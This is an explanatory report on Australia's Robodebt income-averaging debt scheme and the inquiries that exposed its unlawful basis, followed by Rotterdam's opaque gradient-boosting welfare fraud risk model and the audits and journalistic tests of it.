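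But a missing reply is not evidence of earnings, particularly when the letter may have gone to an old address. If McNamara's "most cases" included averaged debts, his claim also assumed that averaging worked, because the department had used it to find many of those reports wrong. Even a report that really was wrong could be out by only a few dollars, because pay periods often did not match Centrelink's fortnights. An officer who still had doubts could have asked the employer, as officers had done before 2015.

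The penalty was even harder to defend because it required separate evidence that the person had failed to report a change in income. The commission found no sign that anyone had considered what justified the penalty. Later internal legal advice seems to have assumed that if averaging produced a debt, the recipient must have failed to report something. Some recipients heard a similar assumption from staff by telephone. A witness told the Senate inquiry that staff had insisted that "your circumstances have changed", when they had not.

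More human involvement would not have been enough to make these debts lawful. In 2015, before the online system existed, the department ran a manual version in which staff also relied on the tax data to raise a debt when a recipient did not respond. The old practice had protected people by requiring an officer to obtain the employer's pay records before deciding. Once the department dropped that requirement, having an official handle the case did not protect them.

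The Senate committee said many people could not challenge unlawful debts because of the "opacity of the system" and their own difficult circumstances. It argued that automation should never displace the right to an explanation. Explanations would probably have exposed the scheme sooner. If each notice had shown the division by 26, many people could have pointed to the fortnights when they had not worked, and staff would have heard the same objection hundreds of times a day. The department might still have ignored the objection, given how it reportedly treated employees who raised it.

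Explanations would have most directly helped people who really did owe money. The commission found that they, too, could not get clear information about how much they owed or why. A woman who had under-declared two weeks' wages, for example, might have accepted a debt of A$80 if she could have seen the payslip it came from. Instead, she could receive a demand for thousands of dollars that did not show how much of it, if any, she actually owed.

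## How Robodebt's basis came to light, 2017 to 2026

In late 2014, before Robodebt began, government lawyers doubted that averaging was lawful. The government stopped raising debts based on averages alone in November 2019, but the public learned how officials had handled the lawyers' early warning only through a royal commission in 2022 and 2023. Between that warning and the commission, an ombudsman, a Senate committee, tribunal members and outside lawyers examined the debts.

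The Department of Human Services ran Centrelink and raised the debts. The Department of Social Services (DSS) was responsible for policy and legislation, and its lawyers gave the 2014 warning.

### The Ombudsman's report of April 2017

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's office received 241 complaints about the online system's debts between November 2016 and January 2017, and opened an investigation on its own initiative. *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system*, by the acting Ombudsman (Glenn, 2017), was most critical of how the department explained itself. The first letter asked people to "confirm" their income. A security guard with irregular shifts confirmed his because the annual total was right, and received a debt of A$3,777.43. The department reduced the debt to zero after he gave more detail about his earnings.

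Another man, "Mr J", called about a debt of A$92.28. After 47 minutes, a staff member told him that the calculation seemed to contain a mistake and that he did not need to do anything. Two days later he received a letter asking him to pay. The department rejected his compensation claim but conceded that several officers' inability to explain the debt "indicates a knowledge gap". Glenn attributed such cases to poor preparation. The department had focused its detailed training on specialist compliance teams, while other staff were mainly supposed to pass callers on.

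He was much less critical of the debts themselves. He was satisfied that they were accurate "based on the information which is available" to the department when it made the decision, and that the system calculated them using rules that accurately reflected the law and policy.

The qualification about available information matters because an annual income total alone cannot establish a debt. In six of Glenn's case studies, debts totalling about A$20,600 fell to about A$1,700 after reassessment. People who complained probably had larger errors than most, but the department could not say how unusual they were. It told Glenn it had never modelled how often averaging made debts too high or too low.

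Glenn corrected one common criticism. The 20 percent "error rate" that journalists and campaigners had cited was the share of people who owed nothing after they explained a discrepancy. That share was about the same under the old manual process, so it did not show that data matching had become worse. It also did not cover people who had failed to explain a discrepancy and received an averaged debt.

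Glenn put most of the legal argument against averaging in an appendix to his report, where he set out the mismatch between the fortnightly income test and annual tax data. The department told him that it had used averaging since the early 1980s. This was a partial defence, but the department's own guidelines allowed averaging only after staff had tried "every possible means" of finding the actual income. The guidelines also warned that averaging over a year gave the wrong result for someone who had worked for only part of it, and that a legally recoverable debt required evidence.

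Glenn did not conclude that the averaged debts lacked a legal basis. He made eight recommendations, including that letters should explain averaging and warn that it could make a debt less accurate. He also recommended that the department help people who could not obtain pay records and evaluate the system before expanding it. The department could have followed the advice on letters in full and still collected debts that it had clearly told people might be wrong.

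### Why the report left out the legal question

Glenn's office had considered whether averaging was lawful and drafted text about it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme later found that DSS had at first given the office only a 2017 in-house legal advice that the department could use averages "as a last resort" if people did not provide their income. The advice cited no legislation or case law.

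When the Ombudsman pressed for earlier advice, senior DSS officials handed over the 2014 warning but claimed that the Department of Human Services had since changed the process to let people correct the tax data, so new legislation was no longer needed. This was untrue, because the proposal had always let people correct the data. It also made no sense legally, because giving someone a chance to correct an average does not turn the average into evidence. The secretary of DSS added a letter stating that the system operated "in line with legislative requirements".

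According to The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious*, the commission found that Glenn had taken none of the possible steps to settle the legal question, but could still have published the draft text. It concluded that his investigation "did more harm than good", because those who wanted the scheme to continue could use the investigation to defend the scheme against critics. Ministers and officials did so for the next two years.

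The Ombudsman's office blamed the departments. At a hearing in March 2023, the commission showed Louise Macleod, a former senior assistant ombudsman, emails from 2014 that she had not seen before about legal problems with averaging. InDaily's *Dept kept documents about robodebt legality from Ombudsman inquiry* (2023) reported her evidence that the office would have publicly called for the government to scrap the scheme if it had had that advice. Her account is hard to reconcile with the commission's later finding that DSS eventually provided the 2014 advice, though both can be true if the emails went further than the advice. Even so, Glenn had two contradictory legal opinions before he published his report, and the report mentioned neither.

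The Ombudsman raised the issue again in 2018. This time officials replied that averages were the best available evidence and that the department used them only when people had not taken the chance to provide better information. In April 2019, the Commonwealth Ombudsman (2019) reported "significant progress" on its 2017 recommendations. The royal commission found that the Department of Human Services had dissuaded the Ombudsman's office from mentioning legality in that report.

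### The Senate and the tribunal

An Australian Senate committee held hearings from March to May 2017 and reported in June. It heard from people with debts, welfare groups, tax officials and debt collectors. The committee noted that full-year tax data did not accurately show when someone had earned their income. It made adverse findings about the scheme but could not order the department to stop it. The government cited the Ombudsman's report in reply.

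Recipients who criticised Centrelink publicly took a personal risk. After one did so in a newspaper, the department released information about her to counter her account, according to press coverage cited in the committee's report. Federal police looked into the disclosure and dropped the matter in May 2017.

Some members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal cancelled debts because an average alone was not evidence of what someone had earned. The law required the secretary of DSS to have due regard to relevant tribunal decisions when applying policy. The two departments had also agreed that significant errors of law should go to DSS, which could consider an appeal to the tribunal's higher level.

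The royal commission found that the Department of Human Services obtained other evidence in each case, as the tribunal had directed, but otherwise ignored the tribunal's decisions. The department corrected the debts of people who won but kept using the same method against everyone else. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, so later claimants could not find and cite them.

The department was entitled to think the tribunal was wrong, but then it should have referred the decisions for appeal. An appeal might have produced a more authoritative ruling against the scheme. By not appealing, the department avoided having to defend the method in public.

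In mid-2018 the department referred one tribunal decision to DSS. The member who made it had relied on an article by Professor Carney, a former tribunal member, who argued that averaging was unlawful. DSS asked the law firm Clayton Utz for advice. In August the firm advised in a draft that the government could not determine someone's entitlement by averaging income reported by employers. DSS never had the draft finalised and did not act on it.

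### Two court cases and the end of averaging

Two people then challenged their debts in the Federal Court. In the first case, Masterton, government lawyers advised the department in March 2019 that averaging could not establish a debt for someone whose income varied, and that no legislation allowed the department to assume otherwise. The department chose to recalculate the debt from other evidence and reduce it to zero, hoping to end the case, rather than defend averaging and obtain a ruling.

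It also sought advice from the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser. He confirmed in September that averaged tax data could not prove a debt without evidence of steady fortnightly income over exactly the period the employer had reported. The government then settled the second case, Amato, and agreed to a court declaration that averaged data was not a valid basis for the debt. On 19 November 2019, shortly before the settlement was formal, the Minister for Government Services announced that the department would stop raising debts based solely on tax data.

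Recipients began a class action the same day, led by Katherine Prygodicz. In May 2020, the Solicitor-General advised that the government was bound to lose the unjust enrichment part of the claim. The government announced that it would refund or cancel any debt based wholly or partly on averaging. It owed about 381,000 people refunds totalling A$746 million and cancelled debts worth A$1.751 billion. Scott Morrison, then prime minister, apologised for the scheme in June 2020, according to a summary in APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission*.

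The government settled the class action that November, on the day the trial was due to start. The Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* reports that the court accepted the terms in June 2021. The government would pay A$112 million in interest, including legal costs, not pursue certain invalid debts, and consent to declarations that some of its decisions were invalid. The public now had an authoritative statement that the debts had lacked a legal basis, but still did not know how much officials had known when they raised them.

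### What the cabinet was not told

A new government set up the royal commission in August 2022. The commission obtained more than 958,000 documents from the Commonwealth. It explained in its report that it had to quote emails and briefs at length to show how it reached its conclusions, because there was so little direct evidence of what had happened.

The documents show that the warning disappeared within a few weeks in early 2015. In February, the Department of Human Services sent ministers a briefing on the plan, which noted DSS's advice that it would need a change in the law. Morrison, then the minister for social services, signed the briefing on 20 February and agreed that the departments should work on the necessary changes. By 3 March, officials had drafted a cabinet proposal that did not mention legal risks or averaging and stated that no legislation was required. It also falsely claimed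 that the new approach would not change how the government assessed income or calculated payments.

The commission did not find it credible that anyone closely involved had believed the plan was changed in those eleven days so that it no longer needed legislation. The proposal still covered the same number of reviews, and the expected gross savings had barely changed, from A$1.2 billion to A$1.1 billion. A law to permit averaging would have had to retrospectively change the basis on which people had received benefits years earlier. The commission thought such a law would certainly have met opposition in parliament and from the public.

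The false statement to the cabinet also affected what ministers later told critics. In early 2017, when newspapers were reporting many wrong debts, ministers insisted that the system had not changed and that they were recovering taxpayers' money. The data matching was old, as Glenn confirmed, but the use of an average as sufficient proof was new.

This history helps to explain why counter staff could not give a proper reason for a debt. If the department had told them that averaging was now the usual method and that government lawyers had doubted its legality, it would have put in writing two facts that the cabinet proposal had left out. Staff were also unlikely to learn from the tribunal's decisions, because these were unpublished and the department treated each defeat as an isolated case. An officer discussing a debt might not have known that the tribunal had rejected the same calculation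 a few days earlier.

Better training might have helped the officers who could not explain the arithmetic to Mr J, but the officials who knew of the legal doubts had also concealed them from the staff who answered the phones.

### The commission's recommendations

The commission made two recommendations specifically on automated decisions. In the first, number 17.1 in the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's list, it advised the government to "consider" legislation creating a consistent legal framework for automation in government services. Wherever an agency uses automated decision-making, the recommendation has three requirements:

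- People affected by decisions should have a clear path to seek review.
- Departmental websites should disclose the use of automated decision-making and describe the process in plain language.
- "Business rules and algorithms should be made available, to enable independent expert scrutiny."

In recommendation 17.2, the Robodebt Royal Commission advised the government to consider giving a new or existing body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions. The audits would cover the technical side of a system and its effects on fairness, bias and ease of use.

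The website requirement covers the general process and would not by itself tell a man why he owes A$2,275. The third requirement is stronger, but Robodebt shows its limits, since Glenn had examined the scheme's business rules and was satisfied with them. Wider access would have helped mainly by letting people like Carney, who did not depend on the department's cooperation, read the same rules and publish their objections.

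Some of the commission's other recommendations deal more directly with how the government hid the problem. The commission said that new budget proposals should state whether they need a change in the law and include any legal advice on that point. It also said that the tribunal's successor should publish first-level social security decisions with significant legal conclusions, and that agency heads should have a legal duty to ensure that their staff help the Ombudsman.

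The commission counted 57 recommendations, while ministers refer to 56 and say the government accepted all of them, at least in principle. The difference is probably because the published list has 56 numbered items and one unnumbered item at the end. That last item would repeal section 34 of the Freedom of Information Act, which exempts cabinet documents from disclosure, and keep them confidential only when there was a specific public-interest reason. Its omission from the ministers' count is notable because the false statement that launched Robodebt was in a cabinet document.

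### Investigations and a second settlement

In a sealed chapter, the royal commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which declined to investigate in June 2024. According to The New Daily (2024), the anti-corruption commission thought it was unlikely to obtain significant new evidence and that an investigation would not add value in the public interest. But in April 2025 it began an investigation, which involved interviews and private hearings with more than 40 witnesses.

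The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, published in March 2026, found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a general manager at the Department of Human Services, had intentionally misled Department of Social Services (DSS) officers in 2015 while they were preparing the cabinet submission. Serena Wilson, a senior DSS official, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The investigation produced new evidence, including admissions by witnesses. But prosecutors could not use key admissions in a criminal trial, and the remaining evidence was too weak to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt, so the commission did not refer either official for prosecution. Michael West Media's *'Grossly disappointing': robodebt victim's despair* (2026) reported that one victim called that decision "grossly disappointing".

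The inquiry cleared the other four, including Morrison. He had signed the briefing that mentioned the need for legislation, then took forward a proposal that stated none was needed. The investigators blamed shortcomings in the departments for his failure to realise that the advice was misleading, according to SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt*.

The government has since released the sealed chapter. Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026) reported that the chapter also recommended investigations by federal police, a legal professional body, department heads and the agency that oversees the public service, and that all of these investigations had finished.

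The royal commission's evidence came too late for the first class-action settlement. Gordon Legal, the claimants' law firm, appealed against that settlement in September 2024, and a year later the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation. In *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*, the attorney-general, Rowland, blamed the former government's policies for the harm. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) put the total at A$548.5 million, which presumably includes legal and administrative costs. The court approved the deal on 23 June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. People who did not register in time get nothing from the deal. About 125,000 had registered, according to Garbutt-Young's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*, so the average payment would be about A$3,800.

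### Reform by September 2026

The government has acted most on the channels officials used to conceal the problem. It introduced a bill that would require public servants to assist the Ombudsman and make it an offence to withhold reasonable help, as described in iTnews' *Gov agencies must allow investigator access to IT systems under robodebt bill*. The National Anti-Corruption Commission said it made no recommendations of its own because the government had already implemented the royal commission's proposals on budget submissions and on how agencies respond to the Ombudsman.

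Progress on regulating automated decisions has been much slower. In November 2023, the government accepted recommendation 17.1, which committed it only to considering a law. It held a public consultation from November 2024 to January 2025. For that consultation, the Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision making by government* identified 46 instances of primary legislation that authorised automated decisions. Some included detailed safeguards, while others only gave permission.

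The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) gives officials who draft new laws firmer instructions. It requires express legal authority wherever a computer system makes an administrative decision under legislation, and requires departments to consult the Attorney-General's Department first. It also lists unclear reasons among the risks of automation. But a requirement for express authority would not have stopped Robodebt, because, as Glenn noted in 2017, social security law already allowed automated decisions. The law did not allow the department to treat an average as proof of income, whether or not it used a computer.

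In July 2026 the government asked the attorney-general to lead work on a framework for automated decisions, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. On 7 September, independent MP Kate Chaney introduced her own bill to carry out both recommendations. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* reported that the bill would require transparency, human oversight and rights of review. It also reported that the government had made no commitment to introduce safeguards, which overlooks the July announcement, although the government had not introduced a bill.

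In April, Kate Chaney MP's *Safeguards are urgently needed to prevent a Robodebt repeat* (2026) had argued that "nothing has changed" while agencies were introducing new automated tools in aged care and disability support. Chaney is right about the missing framework, but her claim is too broad if the changes to budget proposals and the Ombudsman's investigations are in force. The government was unlikely to support her bill. Kate Chaney MP's *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026) reported a spokesperson for the attorney-general as saying her department was still consulting to make sure its own framework would be "appropriate, effective, and durable".

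## Rotterdam, 2017 to 2023: a model too complex to read

A calculator was enough to check a Robodebt debt, but not a score from Rotterdam's welfare model. An official could have examined the whole model and everything the city had recorded about a recipient, and still not have seen why she scored 0.6 and her neighbour 0.4.

Most of what the public knows about how the model worked comes from Lighthouse Reports, the investigative newsroom for which Braun and colleagues analysed it. The city's documents have more detail on how officials used it.

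### From a welfare file to a place on a list

Dutch municipalities pay welfare to people without enough income or savings to live on, and must check that recipients are still entitled to it. Rotterdam calls this check a re-examination (*heronderzoek*). The city cannot interview all of its roughly 30,000 recipients regularly, so it has to choose whom to interview.

The consultancy Accenture helped the city build a model for making that choice, and the city's data scientists developed the later versions. Lighthouse Reports dates the model's use from 2017. Gemeente Rotterdam's *Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA) Rapportage Ontwikkeling algoritme heronderzoeken (Pilotfase)* (2023), the city's privacy assessment for a planned successor, dates it from 2018. Both may be right if the city spent the first year building and testing the model.

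According to the assessment, the data scientists chose the technique that predicted unlawful benefits most reliably for each version. Each version was a completely new model, and even the technique could change, so an official who had learned to interpret the 2018 scores might have had to start again in 2020. Ease of explanation does not seem to have influenced the choice until the city began work on the successor.

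The version the journalists obtained was in use in 2020 and 2021. It had 315 indicators, including age, gender, marital status and neighbourhood. Dozens of others recorded appointments and other contacts with the welfare department. Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023) lists some of the odder indicators, such as how often a person had emailed the city and whether they played sports.

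The city ranked recipients by risk score. Lighthouse Reports writes that officials referred the top 10 percent for investigation. That would be about 3,000 people, but the city investigated an average of 1,000 a year. An appendix to the methodology explains part of the gap. The city typically investigated 1,000 to 1,500 people a year and did not necessarily check the same person two years running, so someone in the top 10 percent was likely to be checked eventually.

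### How boosting builds a score

The model was a gradient boosting machine, which consists of many decision trees. One tree is easy to follow because a recipient's answers to its questions lead to a number. Boosting combines the trees by training each new one to reduce the errors of the earlier ones.

Suppose a city has records of 100 past investigations, 50 labeled "yes fraud" and 50 labeled "no fraud". (About half of Rotterdam's training cases were labeled "yes fraud", but the other figures here are invented.) Before the first tree, the best guess for everybody is 0.5. The first tree divides people by age. Of the 40 people under 35, 26 are labeled "yes fraud", or 65 percent, so the guess was too low by 0.15. Of the 60 older people, 24 are, or 40 percent, so the guess was too high by 0.10. The software applies only a fraction of each correction. If it applies a tenth, the guess moves to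 0.515 for younger people and 0.490 for older people.

The software then recalculates its error for each person and trains the next tree on those errors. That tree might separate people by how long they have lived at their address, and the one after it by language and number of children. In Rotterdam, the software continued until it had 500 trees. A new person's score came from adding up the numbers she reached in each tree.

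The total is F = F₀ + v(h₁ + h₂ + … + h₅₀₀), where F₀ is the starting guess, each h is one tree's correction and v is the fraction of each correction applied. For yes-or-no outcomes, software usually calculates F on a scale called log-odds and converts it to a score with the formula 1/(1 + e^−F).

The small steps tend to make predictions more reliable, because no single tree can change a score much. They also make the trees misleading to read one at a time. Tree 300 might lower the scores of people with debts only because the 299 trees before it had raised them too much. Someone who read only tree 300 would conclude that having debts lowered a person's overall score.

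### One fact with two effects

Even a single tree can give the same fact opposite effects for different people. The invented tree below checks whether the city has recorded that a person has money problems and whether that person shares a home.

| | Lives alone | Shares a home |
|---|---|---|
| Money problems recorded | +0.03 | −0.02 |
| No money problems recorded | −0.01 | +0.04 |

Taking in a housemate lowers the score of a woman with recorded money problems by 0.05 and raises the score of a man without them by 0.05. A scorecard like the one at the Benefits Office would give both the same number of points for sharing a home, which would be wrong for at least one of them. If the city had equal numbers of such women and men, the average effect of sharing a home would be zero, and a summary of the model could list it as unimportant even though it had changed everybody's score.

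In Rotterdam's model, the effect of one fact about a person could depend on the others. Lighthouse Reports describes the model as "highly non-linear", which means that an indicator such as parenthood might affect a man's score and a woman's very differently. The averages it published differ only slightly. Changing a person from a man to a woman raised the score by an average of 0.022 for people without children and 0.018 for people with them. The effect could vary more between individuals, and for some people the same change could even lower the score.

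An official with the model file could still have traced one recipient's route through every tree. This would have given him up to 4,500 answered questions (nine per tree) and 500 small numbers, a complete account of the score but too long to give her over the telephone. Some statistical methods estimate how much each indicator contributed to a particular score, though that is harder than reading the points off a card.

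### Opinions as data

Some of the indicators were caseworkers' opinions. The model used their comments on a recipient's physical appearance, their judgements of traits such as the ability to convince and influence others, and their estimates of how long the person would need to find a job. A caseworker might note someone's low self-esteem to arrange support, and the note would become part of the data behind a fraud score.

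A blank field could also affect a person's score. Lighthouse Reports found that people with poor Dutch were less likely to have comments in fields such as "attitude". The journalists constructed a hypothetical migrant worker, and the missing comments raised his score slightly. An accurate explanation of his flag would have had to mention that nobody had written anything about his attitude. He could hardly dispute that, and it has no bearing on whether he was entitled to welfare.

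These indicators also made the reasons for a score harder to separate. The same journalists found that recipients who had not passed the Dutch language requirement were often the ones caseworkers thought unlikely to find work quickly. If both facts raised a score, choosing language, job prospects or the caseworker's opinion as the reason would be partly a matter of convention.

### What the official and the recipient knew

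According to Gemeente Rotterdam, the official who carries out a re-examination does not know how the city selected the person and follows the same procedure for everyone. The city wrote this in January 2023, when it was selecting people only at random, so the statement is weaker evidence for the years when it used the model. No caseworker's testimony confirms it.

Rotterdam chose people for interviews through a random sample, a themed study of a particular question, or the risk model. If the practice was the same before 2021, an official could not have told whether a person had one of the highest scores in the city or had been picked at random. The official would have known even less than a caseworker at the Benefits Office, who could at least tell that something had singled out the claim.

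The city saw this as a safeguard and also argued that the score determined only whom it invited, while a member of staff always did the substantive check. But that check could extend to the person's home, and small errors led to benefit cuts, large repayment demands or the loss of the benefit. *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm*, an earlier investigation by Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch broadcaster VPRO, reported that since 2018 the city had investigated thousands of people with high scores and ended the benefits of hundreds. Those figures do not show how many of the terminations were right.

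Recipients generally did not learn that a model had picked them. For the earlier investigation, the journalists interviewed people "either definitively or potentially flagged", so even reporters with the source code could not always be sure whether the model had flagged someone. Some of the people interviewed used their right of access under European data protection law to ask how the city had processed their data.

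Reporters traced one woman, Imane, a mother of two born in Morocco, whom the city had investigated repeatedly. The investigations found that she had done nothing wrong, but they affected her mental and physical health. Someone in her position would want to know why the city kept choosing to investigate her. The grounds for each decision would be of little use to her, because each time the city decided that her benefit was in order.

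### The audits of 2021 and the suspension

Two reviews in early 2021 found that the city had not made the model transparent enough. The first came in February from the city's internal auditors, at the request of a director in the welfare department. The second, *gekleurde technologie* ("coloured technology"), came in April from the city's independent auditor, the Rotterdam Court of Audit (Rekenkamer Rotterdam).

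The Court of Audit found that nobody could retrace the choices the city had made on ethical questions when it built the model. Citizens also could not properly see what part the algorithm had played in their invitation to a re-examination. This second failure was separate, because the city could have told recipients in the letter that the model had selected them, even without records of its design choices. Keeping complete records would not have informed them.

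The auditors attributed much of the trouble to how the city had organised the work. It had no full list of its algorithms, nobody with overall responsibility for them, and too little coordination between developers and users. It also had no guidelines for evaluating algorithms and did not test whether they performed better than the methods they replaced. The auditors warned that an indicator in the welfare model, such as low literacy, could stand in for a characteristic on which the city is not allowed to discriminate.

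The city accepted all six of the report's recommendations but also defended the model. In June 2021, the state secretary told the Tweede Kamer that, according to the city, the model estimated a risk and did not detect fraud. That is correct, but it does not address the complaint that people could not find out about the estimate.

FNV and Platform Burgerrechten (2021), a trade union federation and a civil rights group, wanted the city to go further. Four days after the report appeared, they wrote to the city council asking it to stop profiling welfare recipients until it was clear whether and how the city could profile them lawfully. They also wanted the city to help recipients with their paperwork instead of looking for fraud.

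In a July plan, Gemeente Rotterdam (2021) proposed stricter requirements for algorithms whose failure could do more harm. The following March, a minister told the Tweede Kamer that Rotterdam critically examined whether its indicators were useful and non-discriminatory, but needed to keep better records of those tests.

The model's source code included a script to test whether the top tenth contained too many people of a particular gender, age, district or relationship status. The handbook for the city's data scientists did not mention the script, and the city confirmed to Lighthouse Reports that staff had not used it.

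Accounts of the suspension differ slightly. Lighthouse Reports writes that the city put the model on hold in mid-2021, while the trade publication Gemeente.nu reports that the city switched it off immediately after the Court of Audit's report. According to the city's privacy assessment, officials finished the checks based on the last set of scores during 2021, so they probably still interviewed people already on the list.

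The city told the journalists that it had suspended the model because its own assessments had found bias that it could not remove, even after changing the selection of indicators four times. It did not cite the difficulty of explaining the scores as a reason. If the last set of changes had removed the bias, Rotterdam might have continued using a model that its officials could not read.

### How the journalists obtained the model

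Lighthouse Reports spent about two years getting the material and sent more than 100 freedom of information requests in a dozen countries. Of the dozens of cities it contacted, only Rotterdam was willing to share the code. The first release contained the source code, the list of indicators with their relative importance, evaluations of the model's performance and the data scientists' handbook.

The source code alone does not show how a model scores people, because it contains the instructions for training. The questions and numbers in the 500 trees exist only in the trained model file, which Rotterdam agreed to release in the autumn of 2022. The city's director of income, Annemarie de Rotte, said Rotterdam wanted to be open and to learn from others. Lighthouse Reports says the city shared the file when it faced possible court action. Both motives may have contributed, and the city was still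 more open than the others.

The journalists obtained the training data by accident. The city had refused to release the data for privacy reasons and instead sent a web page with a chart for each indicator. The code behind the charts contained the real records, without names, telephone numbers or postcodes. The city later confirmed that it should not have sent the records, reported the disclosure to its privacy officer and asked the journalists to delete them. *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (Feathers, 2023) points out that most municipalities are less forthcoming than Rotterdam.

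With the file, the journalists could calculate scores themselves, and a team at the magazine WIRED worked with them for six months to present the results. They also helped create an online reconstruction that lets readers run the city's model. No welfare recipient could have done this alone, and as far as the published documents show, the city's own caseworkers had no such tool.

### What the tests could explain

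Lighthouse Reports tested the model by changing one characteristic for everyone in the training data and keeping the others the same, to measure its average effect on risk scores. Some changes would have produced impossible combinations, such as parents with no children, so Lighthouse Reports had to work out more than 130 rules about which indicators change together.

Age had by far the strongest influence. In the city's own evaluation, it was nearly three times as important as the next indicator, and changing it alone moved the average score from 0.45 to 0.559, with younger people scoring higher. "Your age raised your score" would therefore often have been an accurate reason to give a young recipient, but a poor one, because the training data included only 52 people under 27. A representative set of the same size would have included about 880. A caseworker giving that reason would have had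 no way of knowing how few examples it was based on.

The model was also hard to interpret because it divided the role of language among about 20 indicators, such as the language a person spoke, how well they knew Dutch and whether they had passed the language requirement. When the journalists changed all the indicators of Dutch proficiency together, people with poor Dutch were about 2.2 times as likely to pass the threshold for a high score as people who spoke it well. Changing any one indicator had a smaller effect, the largest being from not having passed the requirement. A list of the most important indicators could therefore understate the role of language.

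People with the unexplained language code 0 were over-represented among the high scores. The tests do not show that the code itself raised their scores, but if it did, they were selected partly because of a code that nobody at the city understood.

The journalists also made up a profile of a mother of two with money problems and varied her history. Whether she was single made little difference to her risk score, but the length of her current or last relationship did. Her score was highest when the relationship had lasted two years and her money problems had lasted 500 days. An official could have told her those figures, but could not have explained why a two-year relationship should score higher than a five-year one.

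The journalists acknowledged limits to their method. They did not have the labels showing which past cases the city had recorded as fraud, so they could not test whether the high-scoring groups had more irregularities. They tested one version of the model, and about 70 percent of its indicators matched those of 2017–2018. Some of their hypothetical people had combinations of characteristics that seldom occur in practice. Scores were also higher in the training data than in Rotterdam's real welfare population, which affects the size of the differences more than their direction.

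Most of the results are averages, which also limits how well they can explain an individual flag. They show that poor Dutch language skills usually raised scores, but not that they raised Imane's. The journalists could have tested a real recipient by changing her details one at a time, but they would have needed all 315 of her values.

The model also predicted rather weakly. An internal evaluation found it 50 percent more accurate at predicting fraud than random selection. The city's random checks found that about 21 percent of recipients had some kind of irregularity. If the 50 percent refers to the share of checks that find something, the model's share would have been about 32 percent, and roughly two in three flagged people would still have had nothing wrong. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the performance curve for the journalists, called the model "essentially random guessing".

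Gemeente Rotterdam drew the opposite conclusion. It reported that checks based on the model in 2018 to 2021 led to more terminated benefits and repayments than random or themed checks, and argued that the model spared honest recipients a burdensome investigation. Over a thousand checks, a rate of 32 percent rather than 21 would mean about 110 more irregularities found, so Mitchell's description is too harsh if that reading of the figures is right. But the city's evidence concerns how useful the model was for choosing a group to check, and an official facing one flagged person would still have had weak grounds for suspecting her.

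### Nissewaard and its contractor

Rotterdam could release its model because its own staff had the file. Nissewaard, a municipality south-west of the city, relied on predictions from the company Totta Data Lab.

The town hired the company to save time. Checking a file by hand took three hours, according to Gemeente Nissewaard, and the town had about 2,300 files, so checking them all would have taken about 6,900 hours. With the company's predictions, investigators needed to examine only the 40 files with the highest risk, or about 120 hours of work.

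Gemeente Nissewaard told residents in a public leaflet that it sent the files over a secure connection and that Totta looked mainly for combinations of characteristics and for data that stood out. It did not say which combinations mattered. Jesse Luk, one of Totta's founders, said in De Ingenieur's *Algorithm predicts welfare fraud* that the company used deep learning trained on old fraud cases and also marked very unusual files to catch new kinds of fraud. Checks on the ten cases with the highest predicted risk led to sanctions in two to five of them.

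An investigator who received one of those ten files might not have known whether it resembled past fraud or was just odd, and would need to look for different things in each case. An odd file might belong to a person with an unusual but lawful life.

TNO, a Dutch research institute, examined the tool and found that the contractor's compliance was hard to check and that the same input gave different results. The minister reported these findings in answers to the Tweede Kamer. Nissewaard stopped using the tool.

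The second finding is a more serious problem than complexity. If a woman's file ranks 38th in one run and 60th in another, with no change in her data, then nothing about her fully explains why the town checked her. Retraining may be the cause, since deep-learning software usually starts from random values, but that is a guess. Rotterdam's trained model, however, always gave the same score for the same data, which is why outsiders could experiment on it.

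Officials in Nissewaard relied on Totta to explain how the tool worked and could not easily verify its explanations. The national government knew little more. Luk's company had sold its predictions to several municipalities, but the minister told parliament he did not know whether any besides Nissewaard used its services.

### A successor model and a return to random selection

At the end of 2021, on the council's instructions, Rotterdam began preparing a new model that it hoped to use in 2023. It planned to use "glass box" techniques, whose workings people can inspect, so that officials could better explain how the model produced a person's score. Before the model was used, staff would have to write a note on how to explain individual scores, and the responsible member of the city executive would have to approve it.

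The city also changed the training data. The old model had been trained partly on data about people officials had chosen because of anonymous tips or themed studies. If the city had concentrated on young men in one neighbourhood, for example, the model might have reflected the city's past suspicions more than the recipients themselves. The new model would use only data about people selected at random. The data scientists would leave out any indicator with a correlation of 0.3 or more with characteristics such as gender, nationality or age.

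A model trained on random checks is not certain to be more effective than random selection, because it can learn patterns that happen to appear in old cases and do not recur. Gemeente Rotterdam nevertheless claimed that such a model would "by definition" be more effective. The municipality's own risk assessment also stated that even the new model would be hard to explain both fully and briefly to the average resident.

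By mid-2024 the city had apparently not put the successor into use. The entry *Re-examining benefit recipients* in the national Algorithm Register, last changed in July 2024, lists Rotterdam's selection algorithm as out of use since the beginning of 2022, and its impact assessment field is empty. A Gemeente Rotterdam leaflet for people called to a re-examination gives two possible reasons for the call: the city chooses some people at random each year, and it investigates particular subjects.

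Recipients still felt under suspicion after the city stopped using the model. In May 2024 a motion in the city council, the Gemeenteraad Rotterdam, noted that recipients experienced re-examinations as extensive checks carried out because officials suspected them of something, and asked the city to state explicitly that these were not fraud investigations. Gemeente Rotterdam's reply, *Afdoeningsvoorstel motie 'Check de gemeentelijke check'* (2024), promised a plain-language leaflet and a survey of how people had experienced the interview. It added that 89 percent of re-examinations in 2023 had found the benefit to be lawful.

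The Court of Audit's second report, published in 2024, was milder than the first, according to Gemeente.nu, but the court found internal supervision weak and communication with residents about algorithms still not transparent enough. It identified more than 60 algorithms that might carry risks, while the city's register listed 20.

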